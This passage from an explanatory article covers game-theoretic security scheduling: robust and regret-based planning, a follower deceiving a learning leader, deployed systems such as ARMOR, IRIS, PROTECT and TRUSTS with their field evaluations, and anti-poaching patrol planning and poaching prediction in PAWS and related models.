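Plan B has the better worst case, −9 against −10, but it does five points worse than Plan A against attacker 2 and only one point better against attacker 1. Regret is the difference between a plan's payoff and the payoff of the best plan against that attacker. A defender who minimises her largest regret picks Plan A. Sinha lists both the worst-case and regret approaches among the established answers to payoff uncertainty in security games. Another approach is distributionally robust commitment, in which the leader prepares for the worst of several estimates of how likely each type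 of follower is.

Worst-case planning makes most sense where the defender cannot recover from a bad result. Minimizing regret suits her better if she may face many attackers and wants to avoid devoting many patrols to one who never comes. Both rules require her to say which payoffs are possible, and that judgment matters more than the choice of rule. In the three-target game, assuming a range from 4 to 5 would have left her exposed to an attacker with a value of 6.

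Sinha's own model of risk-averse players concerns uncertainty that remains after both know the game, such as weather or the movements of animals. In its main example, a reward *X* is worth

$$-\frac{1}{\theta}\,\log \mathbb{E}\bigl[e^{-\theta X}\bigr]$$

to a player, where a larger θ means more dislike of risk. With θ = 2, an even chance of 0 or 1 is worth 0.28 instead of 0.5.

In experiments with the Lobéké park data, more risk-averse simulated attackers spread their attacks over more targets. The defender had to move coverage accordingly, and in some cases she did better than with a plan that ignored risk. Attackers who follow quantal response also hit many targets, but they do so by error rather than to hedge. A defender who sees only where attacks happen could easily mistake one kind of attacker for the other.

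### Learning the payoffs, and being misled

Repeated attacks give the defender evidence about what attackers want. An attacker who never errs reveals only which target he likes best under the current coverage, so she has to vary the coverage to learn more, as in the method of Letchford and colleagues. An attacker who errs also reveals how strongly he prefers one target to another. For example, if λ is 1 and a quantal attacker strikes Target 1 about 3.8 times as often as Target 3, his expected payoffs at the two targets differ by the logarithm of that ratio, 1.33. A model of such an attacker is also easy to fit. Nguyen and colleagues show that the likelihood function for SUQR has a single peak, so a standard solver finds the best weights.

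All of this assumes that the attacker is not trying to mislead the defender. Birmpas, Gan and colleagues (2020), in *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games*, study a follower who consistently behaves as if he had different payoffs. Here is their example with numbers filled in and the leader's payoff listed first.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 1, 0 | 0, 0.1 |
| Bottom | 0, 1 | 0, 0.1 |

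The leader gains only if she plays Top and the follower plays Left. He will play Left as long as she plays Top at most 90% of the time. If she learns this, she plays Top 90% of the time, and she gets 0.9 and he gets 0.1. But if he acts as if Right were worth 0.9 to him, he plays Left only when she plays Top at most 10% of the time. Nothing in his behaviour shows her that he is pretending, so she concludes that 10% is the best she can do, and she gets 0.1 while he gets 0.9.

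Birmpas and colleagues show that in any finite game the follower can compute the best payoffs to imitate in polynomial time. By giving up an arbitrarily small amount of his own payoff, he can also make the leader's best commitment unique, so he does not have to rely on how she breaks ties.

However, an attacker who deceives the leader has to turn down good opportunities while she is still experimenting. If she plays Top half the time, he must choose Right for 0.1 when Left would give him 0.5. He also needs to know her payoffs to choose what to imitate. Deception therefore suits a patient organisation that expects to attack for years. A lone thief would bear the losses from misleading the police, while other thieves would get most of the benefit.

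The follower also cannot push the leader below her maximin payoff, because she can secure that much without knowing anything about him and would reject any learned commitment that appears worse. In the table above, the maximin payoff is 0, so this guarantee gives her no real protection. In the three-target game, it limits her expected loss to 1.6, compared with 0.67 against an attacker whose payoffs she knows.

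## How have airports, air marshals, ports and trains used it?

Between 2007 and 2012, Milind Tambe's research group at the University of Southern California built scheduling software based on security games for five American agencies. Each system required someone to define the targets and assign a numerical value to the loss of each one, and it had to produce a schedule that officers could follow.

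### Checkpoints and dog teams at Los Angeles airport

The first system, ARMOR (Assistant for Randomized Monitoring over Routes), began scheduling vehicle checkpoints on the roads into Los Angeles International Airport in August 2007. In November it also began scheduling bomb-sniffing dog teams in the eight terminals. *A Framework for Evaluating Deployed Security Systems* (Taylor, Kiekintveld and colleagues, 2010) reports that before ARMOR, the police ran one checkpoint a day, left it in place all day and moved it from road to road in a repeating sequence. Anyone who recorded the locations could predict where the next day's checkpoint would be.

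ARMOR sets up a new game for each time slot. In the checkpoint game that Pita and colleagues describe, the police choose a combination of roads, and the attacker chooses one road or stays away. The payoffs for a road depend on the damage an attacker could do by using it and on the chance that a checkpoint there would catch him, which falls as traffic grows. The developers got these values by interviewing police experts. The police also asked for at least four types of attacker, since a well-financed terrorist can do far more damage than an amateur. With four types, DOBSS solved the dog-team games in under 80 seconds, while the multiple-LP method could not solve games with more than two types within 20 minutes.

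Suppose there are three roads and two checkpoints, and the solution is to put the checkpoints on roads A and B 70% of the time, A and C 15%, and B and C 15%. The software draws one of these pairs at random for each time slot. An officer with specific intelligence can force or forbid a checkpoint on a road, but this can undo the randomisation. If they forbid road C, the software always picks A and B. ARMOR therefore displays a warning when a user forbids a likely combination or forces an unlikely one. Taylor and colleagues report that in practice users did not change the schedules.

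The first dog schedules prescribed patrols in great detail, but officers preferred a looser version that let them respond to events. At the checkpoints, the system removed much of the officers' discretion over which cars to search, so airport employees faced more searches than before (Route Fifty, *LAX goes reliably random*, 2008). Officers had inspected 285,589 vehicles at the checkpoints by January 2009 (Jain, Tsai and colleagues, *Software Assistants for Randomized Patrol Planning*, 2010).

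### Air marshals and airport security staff

IRIS (Intelligent Randomization in Scheduling) assigns US federal air marshals to flights. Each flight is a target, and a marshal can cover only the flights he can reach from his home location. At the airport, experts could enter four payoffs per terminal by hand, but there are tens of thousands of flights a day, too many for manual entry. Tsai, Rathi and colleagues, in *IRIS*, therefore compute each flight's payoffs from attributes such as the number of passengers, the flight path and the cities at either end. Some flights carry no passengers and only move an aircraft to where the airline needs it next, while others pass over crowded cities.

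IRIS first used ERASER-C, the program that can return impossible coverage when different marshals can fly different tours. *PROTECT in the Ports of Boston, New York and Beyond* (Shieh, An and colleagues, 2012) lists IRIS's solver as ASPEN, which avoids that error. The Federal Air Marshal Service began using IRIS in October 2009, in a limited trial on international flights.

GUARDS (Game-theoretic Unpredictable and Randomly Deployed Security) is for the US Transportation Security Administration, whose airport staff have hundreds of possible security activities and cannot run all of them all the time. The game therefore has to choose among different kinds of activities to guard against many threats. According to Airport Technology's *Game theory at Los Angeles Airport*, the agency was evaluating a prototype for possible use at hundreds of airports. Shieh and colleagues still described it as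 under evaluation in 2012.

### Coast Guard patrols

PROTECT (Port Resilience Operational/Tactical Enforcement to Combat Terrorism) schedules US Coast Guard boat patrols. According to Defense Media Network, the Coast Guard considered every port in the country as a test site and chose Boston for its fairly simple geography and mix of critical infrastructure. Patrols there began following PROTECT's schedules in April 2011.

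The developers first treated every target as a separate stop. That required travel times between hundreds of pairs of targets, ignored that a crew can watch several targets at once, and struck the Coast Guard as micromanagement. The second design groups nearby targets into patrol areas, of which Boston has nine. A patrol is a loop that starts and ends at the base area within a time limit. In each area the crew carries out a short or a long activity. The long one is more likely to catch an attacker but leaves time for fewer areas. Either can miss an attacker, so a visit protects a target only with some probability. If the Coast Guard's payoff is 150 for catching an attacker and −50 for missing him, and a short activity catches him half the time, the expected payoff of a short visit is 50.

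A contracted risk-analysis firm valued Boston's targets by economic damage, injury and loss of life. As a first step, the developers made the game zero-sum. They modelled the attacker with quantal response, in which a higher λ means fewer errors. Coast Guard experts ruled out both an attacker who picks at random and one who never errs. The developers chose λ = 1.5, which gave the best average result against attackers with λ between 0.5 and 4. This value applies only to Boston's payoffs, because doubling every payoff would halve the λ that describes the same behaviour.

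The order in which a boat visits the areas does not change the payoffs, so PROTECT treats all loops with the same areas and activities as one option. It also drops any option that is worse than another in some area and equal in the rest. For patrols of up to 90 minutes, these steps cut memory use from 540 to 20 megabytes and computing time from 30 to 11 seconds. After computing the probabilities, the software picks one of the matching loops and a start time at random, which makes the boat harder to anticipate.

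The randomness puzzled users. One asked why the boats kept returning to the same area. The reason was its value, about ten times that of the areas they seldom visited. Another noticed that no patrol in 60 days had started at 4 a.m. or 4 p.m. and wondered whether the program was faulty. If each of 60 patrols starts at an hour chosen at random from 24, any given hour has about an 8% chance of never coming up, so about two hours should be missing on average. The developers wrote a briefing on probability for the Coast Guard.

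New York adopted the system in early 2012, and the Coast Guard then decided to extend it to Los Angeles and Long Beach, as The Maritime Executive's *USC Engineered AntiTerrorism System Deployed at Ports of Los Angeles and Long* reported.

### Fare inspection on trains

Los Angeles Metro Rail had no ticket barriers and carried about 300,000 riders a day, and one estimate put the loss from fare evasion at $5.6 million. Yin, Jiang and colleagues (2012), in *TRUSTS*, treat the sheriff's department as the leader and the riders as a very large number of followers who each decide whether to buy a ticket. The payoffs are mostly money, so they depend much less on expert opinion than the payoffs for a terrorist attack. A rider in the model evades if the fine multiplied by the chance of inspection is less than the $1.50 fare.

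A patrol alternates between checks at stations and on trains, so it has to fit the timetable. The designers kept patrols simple to make them easier to follow, but in four of the first five trials something interrupted the schedule. An officer who stops to write a citation misses the next train and can't follow the rest of the schedule. Delle Fave, Jiang and colleagues (2014), in *Game-Theoretic Security Patrolling with Dynamic Execution Uncertainty*, replaced the fixed schedule with a plan that covers every station and time, using a Markov decision process (a model of step-by-step choices with partly random results). A delayed officer gets a new schedule from a smartphone app, starting from his current location. In simulations with a 5% chance of a delay, officers who abandoned a fixed schedule at the first interruption brought in 73.5% as much revenue as officers with the new plan.

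### Payoffs computed inside the model

The easiest way to evaluate these schedules is with the model that generates them. Pita and colleagues compared ARMOR with a roster that sends dogs to every terminal equally often. On one Friday, the police's expected payoff was −1.47 with six dog teams on the uniform roster and 1.37 with three teams on ARMOR's.

With equal numbers of teams, ARMOR's roster cannot do worse than the uniform one, because the solver computes the best roster for the same payoffs and attacker. Its win with half as many teams was not guaranteed, and that result shows how much the weighting matters if those payoffs are right. A uniform roster is also a weak baseline, since it gives an obscure terminal as many dogs as a crowded one. Tsai and colleagues found that weighting patrols by the value of each target does better than uniform patrols.

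Tests that change the assumptions are more informative. When Taylor and colleagues quadrupled the police's losses from successful attacks, the best strategy stayed the same with one or three checkpoints and changed slightly with two. They also let an indifferent attacker choose at random, or choose whatever hurt the police most, and the payoff from the dog patrols hardly changed. That is reassuring, because ties can greatly reduce a defender's payoff in other games. The effect may have been small here because the airport's payoffs are close to zero-sum, and ties do not matter in zero-sum games.

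Shieh and colleagues tested what happens when boat crews do not deliver the planned coverage, for example because the Coast Guard calls them away. With errors of up to 20 percentage points, the quantal plan beat the plan for a perfect attacker at every value of λ they tried, from 0 to 6. The plan for a perfect attacker leaves several targets equally attractive, so he can exploit a shortfall at any of them, whereas the quantal plan usually has only one weakest target.

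### Predictability before and after

Changes in the rosters are easier to verify because doing so doesn't require guessing how attackers think. Los Angeles airport went from one checkpoint in a repeating sequence to several that move during the day. Over two weeks in the same shift, one checkpoint's share of use rose from zero to 14% and another's from 5% to 24%.

Before PROTECT, Coast Guard patrols in Boston peaked on one day of the week and dropped sharply on another, and on some days boats visited the more valuable areas less often than less valuable ones. Under PROTECT the weekly dip disappeared, and the valuable areas got more visits throughout the week.

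The software was only partly responsible for these improvements. A larger security budget allowed the airport to run more checkpoints, and Boston had redrawn its patrol areas. Rolling dice to schedule patrols would also have removed the repeating sequence and the weekly dip, but it would not have kept the boats returning to the valuable areas.

### Judgements by experts and mock attackers

Senior officers praised ARMOR, and in an outside review, Israeli transport security experts called it a key part of the airport's defences. They would probably notice an obvious flaw, but they cannot see how many attackers its schedules have deterred.

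The Coast Guard also set up a team to look at the port of Boston as attackers with ties to al-Qaeda would. The team judged that patrols deterred attackers better after PROTECT than before. However, it had also given the boat crews better guidance on how to patrol, so it was partly assessing its own work. That guidance makes another result hard to interpret. There were no documented reports of illicit activity before PROTECT, and crews reported some afterwards with no additional boats or staff. PROTECT may have put the crews in better places, or the guidance may have led them to look more carefully.

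### The Los Angeles transit trial

Fare evasion happens often enough to measure, so Delle Fave and colleagues could compare two kinds of patrol schedule in the field. The trial ran on the Blue Line for 21 weekdays in July and August 2013. Each day a team of two officers patrolled for up to two hours, following either a game-theoretic schedule or one that chose each move uniformly at random. The officers did not know which kind they had. With either kind, they could request a new schedule after a delay or move to a place they thought more promising.

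| | Game-theoretic schedule | Uniform random schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Days | 11 | 10 |
| Minutes on patrol | 855 | 765 |
| Passengers checked per 30 minutes | 96.77 | 60.85 |
| Fare evaders caught per 30 minutes | 15.52 | 9.55 |
| Share of checked passengers caught | 16.0% | 15.7% |
| New schedules requested after delays | 18 | 16 |
| New schedules requested by choice | 0 | 8 |

Officers on the game-theoretic schedule caught 63% more fare evaders, counting warnings, citations and arrests, a statistically significant difference. They caught more because they checked 59% more passengers. The chance that a checked passenger had no valid ticket was nearly the same under both schedules. The model used ridership figures to send officers where there were more people, but it did not find places where a larger share of riders evaded fares.

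On eight of the ten days, officers on the random schedules used their own judgement to move somewhere better, which helped those schedules. They never did this with the game-theoretic schedules, which makes the result more impressive. The statistics are somewhat weaker than they look, because Delle Fave and colleagues treated each half-hour as a separate observation. They did so because officers never checked the same rider twice, but the half-hours of one patrol share the same officers, day and time.

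The trial also did not test commitment, because riders could not have learned the probabilities and responded to them when patrols ran two hours a day for a few weeks. Because the game is zero-sum, the computed schedule is also the maximin schedule, so the trial compared maximin patrols with random ones. A team that always went to the busiest stations might have caught just as many evaders in that time, but Delle Fave and colleagues say they had no time to test this. That strategy would do worse later, once regular riders had learned where to expect the officers.

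A longer trial would need a measure of success other than the number of evaders caught, because TRUSTS aims to make riders buy tickets, and a patrol that achieved this would catch fewer evaders each month. Delle Fave and colleagues propose a controlled experiment lasting about a year, but they note that security agencies avoid long trials because these interfere with daily work. *Security Games in the Field*, a further study by Delle Fave, Brown and colleagues, extended transit patrols to address fare evasion, terrorism and ordinary crime together.

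### Attacks too rare to count

No such comparison is possible for terrorist attacks, because measuring deterrence would require counting attacks that did not happen. Suppose an airport faces one attempted attack every ten years on average, and new patrols halve that rate. The chance of a decade without an attempt would rise from 37% to 61%, so even ten quiet years would be weak evidence that the patrols worked.

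Arrests do not establish whether the checkpoints prevent attacks. In January 2009, seven stops at ARMOR's checkpoints turned up firearms and led to five arrests, which Taylor and colleagues call encouraging but not conclusive. Nobody knows how many guns got past the checkpoints, and a driver with a gun in the car may have no plan to attack anything. Finds may increase because the checkpoints have improved or because more people are carrying weapons, and they may decrease because the checkpoints are deterring people or missing them.

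Switching the system on and off on different days would show its effect more clearly, but Taylor and colleagues consider this impractical at best and unethical at worst. Staged attacks put the people involved at risk unless some guards know in advance, and telling them makes the test less realistic. Comparing arrests at checkpoints with arrests by other means would help, but the police treat those figures as sensitive.

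The developers reply that no single test can show whether a security system works. Because an agency has to schedule its patrols somehow, they ask whether the software does better than handmade or uniform rosters, and they look for agreement among several imperfect tests. Calculations, laboratory games, arrests and expert opinion all favour ARMOR. The developers also argue that the airport's police have done their job if the patrols lead an attacker to choose another target. That is a fair way to judge the police, but the country as a whole gains only if the other target is less valuable or harder to attack.

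This is a good argument for replacing a fixed sequence of checkpoints, because the old roster was plainly exploitable and the software was cheap to introduce. It is a weaker argument for computing the exact optimum. The calculations and the laboratory games both take the payoffs as given, and the developers ran nearly all the tests themselves. The transit trial and the laboratory comparison of ARMOR both used uniform random schedules as the baseline, so a simple rule that sends more patrols to more important places might achieve much of the same gain.

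### Are the systems still running?

It is unclear whether any of the five agencies still uses its software in 2026. The accounts of the systems at work date from 2008 to 2014. In *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation*, co-written with Tambe, Kim, Choo and colleagues (2026) list the airport, air marshal and Coast Guard systems as successful deployments, but do not say whether they are still in use. Their list does not include GUARDS or TRUSTS. Citing earlier work, they put the savings to the US government at more than $100 million.

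## How is the model adapted to protect wildlife?

Poaching is frequent, whereas an airport may go decades without an attack. In *Stay Ahead of Poachers*, Xu, Gholami and colleagues (2019) analysed six years of patrol records from Murchison Falls National Park in Uganda. Each record covered one square kilometre over three months, and rangers had found signs of poaching in one of every seven records.

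Poachers attack often, which gives rangers data that airport police never get. Poachers also differ from the attackers that airport police face. Many work the same park season after season, and someone who sets snares every week will not study the patrols for months before each attack. Rangers have far more ground to cover than airport police. In Srepok Wildlife Sanctuary in Cambodia, 72 rangers guard 4,300 square kilometres, or about 60 square kilometres each.

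### A game played in rounds

*When Security Games Go Green* (Fang, Stone and Tambe, 2015) defines a green security game as a security game between one defender and several attackers over a fixed number of rounds. At the start of each round, which might last a month, the defender chooses the probability of covering each target. Each day, she randomly assigns guards according to those probabilities, and each attacker picks a target. At the end of the round, she can use information about the snares her rangers have found to plan the next one.

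The attackers' picture of the patrols may be out of date. In round *t* they respond not to the true coverage $c^t$ but to a weighted average of recent rounds,

$$\eta^t = \alpha_0 c^t + \alpha_1 c^{t-1} + \dots + \alpha_\Gamma c^{t-\Gamma},$$

where the weights add up to 1 and Γ is the number of past rounds they remember. If $\alpha_0 = 1$, they know the current plan, as in an ordinary Stackelberg game. Each attacker then chooses a target according to SUQR, the model of a fallible attacker who weighs coverage, reward and penalty.

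A defender can exploit the delay in poachers' response to patrols. Suppose one ranger guards a park with two equally valuable halves. If she picks a half at random each day, she catches 50% of the snares. Now suppose the poachers change their habits every two weeks, based on the patrols they last saw. She can guard only the north for the first two weeks and still catch half the snares, because the poachers are still splitting them evenly. They then move all their snares to the south, so she guards only the south for the next two weeks and catches every snare, which brings her average for the month to 75%.

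This gain depends on the poachers not knowing the defender's plan, unlike the gain from commitment in the airport game, which depends on the attacker knowing it. If the poachers worked out that she switches every two weeks, they could avoid every patrol.

Planning only a little way ahead can also backfire. Suppose a poacher always goes to the area that was unguarded in the last round, and the defender has just guarded Area 1. When he strikes Area 2, she earns 100 if she is guarding it and 3 if she is not. When he strikes Area 1, she earns 2 if she is guarding it and 1 if she is not. If she plans two rounds ahead, she prefers to leave Area 2 open now and catch him there next round, for a total of 103, because catching him now and guarding Area 1 next round would total 102. She reasons the same way in the next round and waits again, so she earns 3 a round until the game is nearly over. If she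 alternated between the areas, she would average 51.

Fang, Stone and Tambe therefore also compute a short sequence of plans for the guards to repeat, which is also easier to explain to them. When poachers remember only the last round and the game is long, the best sequence of four plans gives the guards at least about three-quarters of the highest possible payoff, on a normalised scale.

In tests of these methods on simulated poachers, looking two rounds ahead clearly beat using one fixed plan when the poachers gave the current plan less than half the weight. When the poachers knew the current plan, all the methods did about equally well. Overestimating the poachers' memory was safer than underestimating it, because poachers who remember more than the defender expects can exploit her sequence of plans.

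The defender also has to learn the poachers' SUQR weights from their snares, and one snare provides little evidence. If a poacher sets a snare in the more heavily patrolled of two otherwise equal areas, a method that picks the weights that best fit this single choice will give patrols an unlimited positive weight, as if they attracted him. Fang, Stone and Tambe instead assign probabilities to a range of plausible weights and adjust them a little after each find. Haskell, Kar and colleagues, in *Robust Protection of Fisheries with COmPASS*, faced a similar shortage of data when they planned US Coast Guard patrols against illegal fishing in the Gulf of Mexico.

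Two studies continue this work, again with simulated poachers. In *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026), rangers choose among 23 patrol schedules and use where a poacher strikes to infer how much he values each of 23 places. *Leveraging Machine-Learned Advice in Strategic Interactions with No-Regret Learners* (2026) tests ways for rangers to use a machine-learned recommendation against elephant poachers who are also learning.

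### What the 2014 trials exposed

PAWS, the system for planning foot patrols, follows the same cycle of patrolling, collecting data and planning again. Rangers first tried an early version for three days in Uganda's Queen Elizabeth National Park in spring 2014. A four-day patrol with the conservation groups Panthera and Rimba followed in a Malaysian forest that November.

The early version divided the park into a grid and drew straight patrol routes between cells. In Uganda one route crossed a lake, and the patrol walked around it. In Malaysia a route led north over ground so steep that the patrol went north-west instead. Fang and colleagues were surprised at how much terrain mattered, because earlier researchers on security games had ignored it.

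The trials exposed other faults. The early version treated animal numbers as known and fixed, although animals move with the seasons. It could not produce detailed routes for a large area. It also computed the coverage of each cell separately, without checking whether a patrol could walk a route that provided that coverage.

Members of the research team then joined patrols in the forest. They found signs of both animals and people along the ridgelines and learned how tiring the climbs were. Tigers travel along ridges and streams, so poachers set traps there. Rangers also find these routes easier to walk than the slopes.

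### A street map for a forest

The redesigned PAWS keeps cells of one square kilometre as the targets but splits each into 50-metre squares for planning routes. It builds a kind of street map from these squares. Lakes are impassable, while ridgelines and old patrol tracks are easy to walk along. The software marks the base camps and the access points where a patrol can easily cross from one cell to the next. Within each cell, it joins the access points by the least tiring paths.

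The model measures effort as the equivalent distance on flat ground. On gentle slopes, each metre of height gained counts as about eight extra metres of walking, so a 5-kilometre walk that climbs 300 metres counts as roughly 7.4 kilometres. Routes cannot cross slopes steeper than 30 degrees, and leaving a ridge or stream adds a penalty. Every route starts and ends at the camp and may use up to 10 kilometres of effort a day. A route protects a cell if it passes through enough of the cell, for example the parts that hold half its animals.

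Later changes dealt with smaller problems. Some routes led up a mountain, a short way down the other side and back up, and patrollers would skip the descent. The designers made mountaintops into access points so that routes could turn around there. They limited working time as well as distance, because rangers stop to record every sign they find. Walking out and back along one ridge is quicker than walking a loop of the same length, because the rangers record the signs only once.

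On average, about 9,000 of the small squares, spread over 23 cells, lie within a day's reach of a camp. The street map reduces them to 194 access points, but about 10<sup>12</sup> routes are still possible. Simulated wildlife games are usually far smaller. In one of Sinha's test games, two patrols that had to return to base within seven steps had 2,704 joint plans.

### From ideal coverage to routes

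*Deploying PAWS*, by Fang, Nguyen and colleagues, describes the game in PAWS as zero-sum. Because nobody knows exactly how many animals live in each cell, PAWS gives each cell a range of payoffs, with narrower ranges where rangers patrol often. It then looks for the patrol coverage with the smallest maximum regret, assuming poachers behave according to the SUQR model.

PAWS first computes this coverage as if rangers could appear in any cell without walking there. A four-cell example from the project shows how this can go wrong. The camp is in Cell 1, and each of the three possible routes protects Cell 1 and one other cell.

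| Cell | Ideal coverage | Possible coverage with one patrol a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (camp) | 0.8 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 1/6 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 5/12 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 5/12 |

The ideal figures look feasible, since they add up to 2 and each route protects two cells. But every visit to Cells 2, 3 or 4 also passes through Cell 1, so the coverage of Cell 1 must be at least the sum of the other three:

$$c_1 \ge c_2 + c_3 + c_4.$$

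The ideal plan has 0.8 on the left and 1.2 on the right. The last column of the table shows the protection one daily patrol can provide if it keeps Cells 2, 3 and 4 in the ideal proportions. The camp's cell gets more protection than it needs, and the others get less.

PAWS finds such conflicts by trying to build the ideal coverage out of real routes. It adds one route at a time, much as ASPEN adds rosters of air marshals, so it never has to list all 10<sup>12</sup> routes. To find each new route, it generates many candidates by a partly random process that favours places with a lot of unprotected value for the distance, and keeps the best. If no mix of routes can deliver the coverage, PAWS adds a constraint like the one above and computes the ideal coverage again. It stops when a mix of real routes matches the coverage. On average, only about 12 routes in the final mix have a probability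 above 0.001.

Rangers can also choose how often the software sends them into unfamiliar areas. Known routes are easier to follow and need less equipment and experience. But if rangers never left them, poachers would notice and work elsewhere, and the rangers would collect no data from the rest of the park.

### Predicting poaching from patrol records

SUQR describes a target by three numbers, but park staff know much more about each cell, such as its distance to the nearest road, river and village. By 2019, rangers in more than 800 protected areas were recording their patrols with a program called SMART. Researchers began to use such records to predict poaching directly. *Generative AI Against Poaching* (Kong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) traces this change through a series of models, including one from 2016 that treated poaching and its detection as separate events. A year later, a group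 of decision trees, which sort cases by yes-or-no questions, was more accurate and faster.

Xu and colleagues label each cell for every three-month period as positive if rangers found signs of poaching there and negative if they did not. Positive labels are reliable, but a negative one may only mean that the rangers missed a well-hidden snare. If half the cells contain snares and rangers find them on 30% of visits to such cells, two visits that find nothing lower the chance that a cell has snares only from 50% to 33%.

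The errors are also uneven. Rangers find more poaching in cells they patrol more, so a simple model partly learns where rangers go instead of where poachers go. If rangers follow its forecasts, they will return to the same places and collect more evidence that seems to confirm the forecasts.

The problem is worst in Srepok, where rangers travel by motorbike and can't search as carefully. Only 155 of the 43,269 records there are positive, so a model that always predicted "no poaching" would be right 99.6% of the time without identifying any poaching.

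iWare-E, a method from 2018, discounts the less reliable labels. It trains several models on different parts of the data. One might use every record, another might drop the negative records with less than a kilometre of patrolling, and a third might drop those with less than two. All of them keep every positive record. The method then combines their predictions. Xu and colleagues improved it by choosing the cut-offs so that each model gets a similar amount of data, and by fitting the weight of each model instead of counting them equally.

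The models were trained on three years of records and used to predict the fourth year. The table gives the chance that a model ranks a cell where rangers found poaching above one where they found none, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Park | Positive records | Decision trees alone | Decision trees with iWare-E | Gaussian processes with iWare-E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Murchison Falls | 14.3% | 0.599 | 0.699 | 0.697 |
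| Queen Elizabeth | 4.7% | 0.626 | 0.720 | 0.721 |
| Srepok, all year | 0.36% | 0.648 | 0.716 | 0.784 |
| Srepok, dry season | 0.25% | 0.501 | 0.622 | 0.757 |

The Gaussian process, a statistical method that predicts similar results for similar cells, helps most where records of poaching are rarest. All these scores can measure only how well a model predicts the poaching that rangers found, because nobody knows how much they missed.

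### Planning with an uncertain forecast

A Gaussian process also estimates how uncertain each prediction is. In Murchison Falls, the uncertainty was highest in the south-east, where rangers had rarely patrolled. Decision trees can estimate uncertainty too, but in a test their estimates had a 0.98 correlation with the predicted risk, so they added almost no information.

For each cell, Xu and colleagues' planner takes from the forecast a curve that links the distance patrolled to the chance of finding poaching. It approximates the curves with straight segments, which makes the problem a mixed-integer linear program, and looks for routes from a patrol post and back that find the most. To allow for uncertainty, it gives a cell *v* that receives patrol effort *c* the value

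$$U_v(c) = g_v(c)\,\bigl(1 - \beta\,\nu_v(c)\bigr),$$

where $g_v$ is the predicted chance of finding poaching, $\nu_v$ is the uncertainty on a scale from 0 to 1, and β sets how cautious the planner is. Suppose a little-known cell has a predicted chance of 30% and an uncertainty of 0.8, while a familiar one has 20% and 0.1. With β = 0, the planner prefers the little-known cell. With β = 1, the values are 0.06 and 0.18, and it prefers the familiar one.

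Xu and colleagues report that allowing for uncertainty increases the detection of snares by 30% on average. They calculated this figure from recorded data, comparing the plans by a value discounted for uncertainty, which the cautious plan is designed to maximise. The figure therefore measures how much uncertainty changes the plan, not how many more snares a park's rangers would find.

Caution also has a long-term drawback, because rangers who avoid uncertain areas never learn what is there. Xu and colleagues point out that planners could use the same estimates to send patrols to those areas on purpose.

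The planner also differs from the original game in how it models poachers and rewards rangers. Each poacher belongs to one cell and either attacks there or stays away, so the planner cannot represent a poacher who moves his snares to another cell. Field studies that Kong and colleagues cite suggest that patrols do push poaching into neighbouring cells. The planner also rewards rangers for finding snares, so a patrol that deterred every poacher would score zero.

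### Diffusion models

Newer work uses diffusion models, the technique behind many image generators. Such a model learns to turn random noise, step by step, into realistic examples, in this case maps of how many snares poachers set in each cell. *Robust Optimization with Diffusion Models for Green Security* (2025) was the first to apply diffusion models to poaching. On records from Murchison Falls, its model had an average squared error of 23.46, 3 to 4% lower than a Gaussian process (24.21) and linear regression (24.40).

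The planner in the same work prepares for the worst pattern of poaching within a set distance of the forecast. On recorded and synthetic data, this reduced average regret by 62 to 74% compared with plans that trusted the forecast. That suggests planning for the worst case matters more than the slightly better forecast. But recorded poachers cannot react to a new patrol plan, so tests of this kind cannot show how real poachers would respond.

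Kong and colleagues got a less encouraging result for diffusion when they added terrain and weather to the data. They scored the models on how well they picked out the few cells where rangers found poaching, and a higher score is better:

| Model | Murchison Falls | Queen Elizabeth |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.367 | 0.186 |
| Graph neural network | 0.384 | 0.162 |
| Diffusion model | 0.347 | 0.155 |
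| WildFlow | 0.411 | 0.205 |

Logistic regression, a simple statistical method, outperformed the diffusion model in both parks. The models train on only three years of data because older records predict current poaching poorly, and flexible models tend to need more data.

WildFlow, Kong and colleagues' model, starts from a linear forecast instead of noise and learns to correct it. It separately estimates the probability that poachers are active in a cell and the probability that visiting rangers find their snares if they are. Without the second estimate, its average score in Murchison Falls fell from 0.41 to 0.30, below that of a logistic regression that included it. Correcting for missed snares therefore seems to matter more than the choice of model, although some of the drop may arise because the score depends on what rangers find.

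These results come only from recorded data on areas around the cells with the most known poaching. In August 2025, Kong and colleagues were still planning field trials in Murchison Falls and Nigeria's Cross River National Park.

### Villagers on fixed rounds

Some parks also recruit people from nearby villages, who can remove snares but cannot follow a random schedule. In a protected tiger habitat in north-east China, each villager patrols one area of two by two kilometres at least twice a week throughout the season. Rangers cover several areas a week and change them every week. *Improving Community-Participated Patrol for Anti-Poaching* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) models the two groups together. The rangers randomise their patrols, the villagers keep to fixed areas, and a poacher who knows both plans picks the area that is best for him.

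Fixed rounds waste some protection. If an area needs coverage of 0.25 to become unattractive and a villager provides 0.4, the extra 0.15 is wasted, whereas a ranger could spend that time elsewhere. The algorithm places the villagers first, each in the area that is most attractive to the poacher at that point. It then spreads the rangers' time over the most attractive areas, as ORIGAMI does with guards, and swaps a villager for ranger time wherever that reduces the waste. This takes polynomial time if all villagers are equally good at finding snares, but the problem is NP-hard if their skill differs.

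Wu and colleagues applied the model to 21 areas, using the density of deer and wild boar to estimate each area's value to a poacher. They did not know how effective rangers and villagers were, so they tried 45 combinations of assumed values. The computed plan improved the defender's expected payoff by 26 to 153% over the existing patrols, and by 83% on average. An improvement was guaranteed, as it was when ARMOR was compared with a uniform roster that used the same number of dog teams. The percentages also depend on where zero is set on the payoff scale.

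The advice on hiring is easier to use, but it depends heavily on how much coverage rangers and villagers provide, which is unknown. A ranger costs three times as much as a villager. If a ranger provides coverage of 0.8 and a villager 0.2, extra money should go to rangers first. If the figures are 0.6 and 0.4, all of it should go to villagers. Wu and colleagues plan to narrow the range of possible values with a competition in which people search for poaching tools hidden in known places.

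## What happened when rangers followed the computed patrols?

By 2019, rangers had tried PAWS in four protected areas. In Malaysia they walked routes computed from the game. Apart from the short trial of the early version in 2014, rangers in Cambodia and two Ugandan parks tested only the PAWS forecasts. Researchers chose areas with different predicted risks, and the rangers decided how to search them.

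### Computed routes in Malaysia

By August 2015, patrols in a protected Malaysian forest were following routes from the redesigned PAWS. Each trip lasted four or five days, with three to seven people walking about 9 kilometres a day from a base camp. Fang and colleagues compared 130 kilometres of these patrols, about 14 days of walking, with earlier patrols in the same forest.

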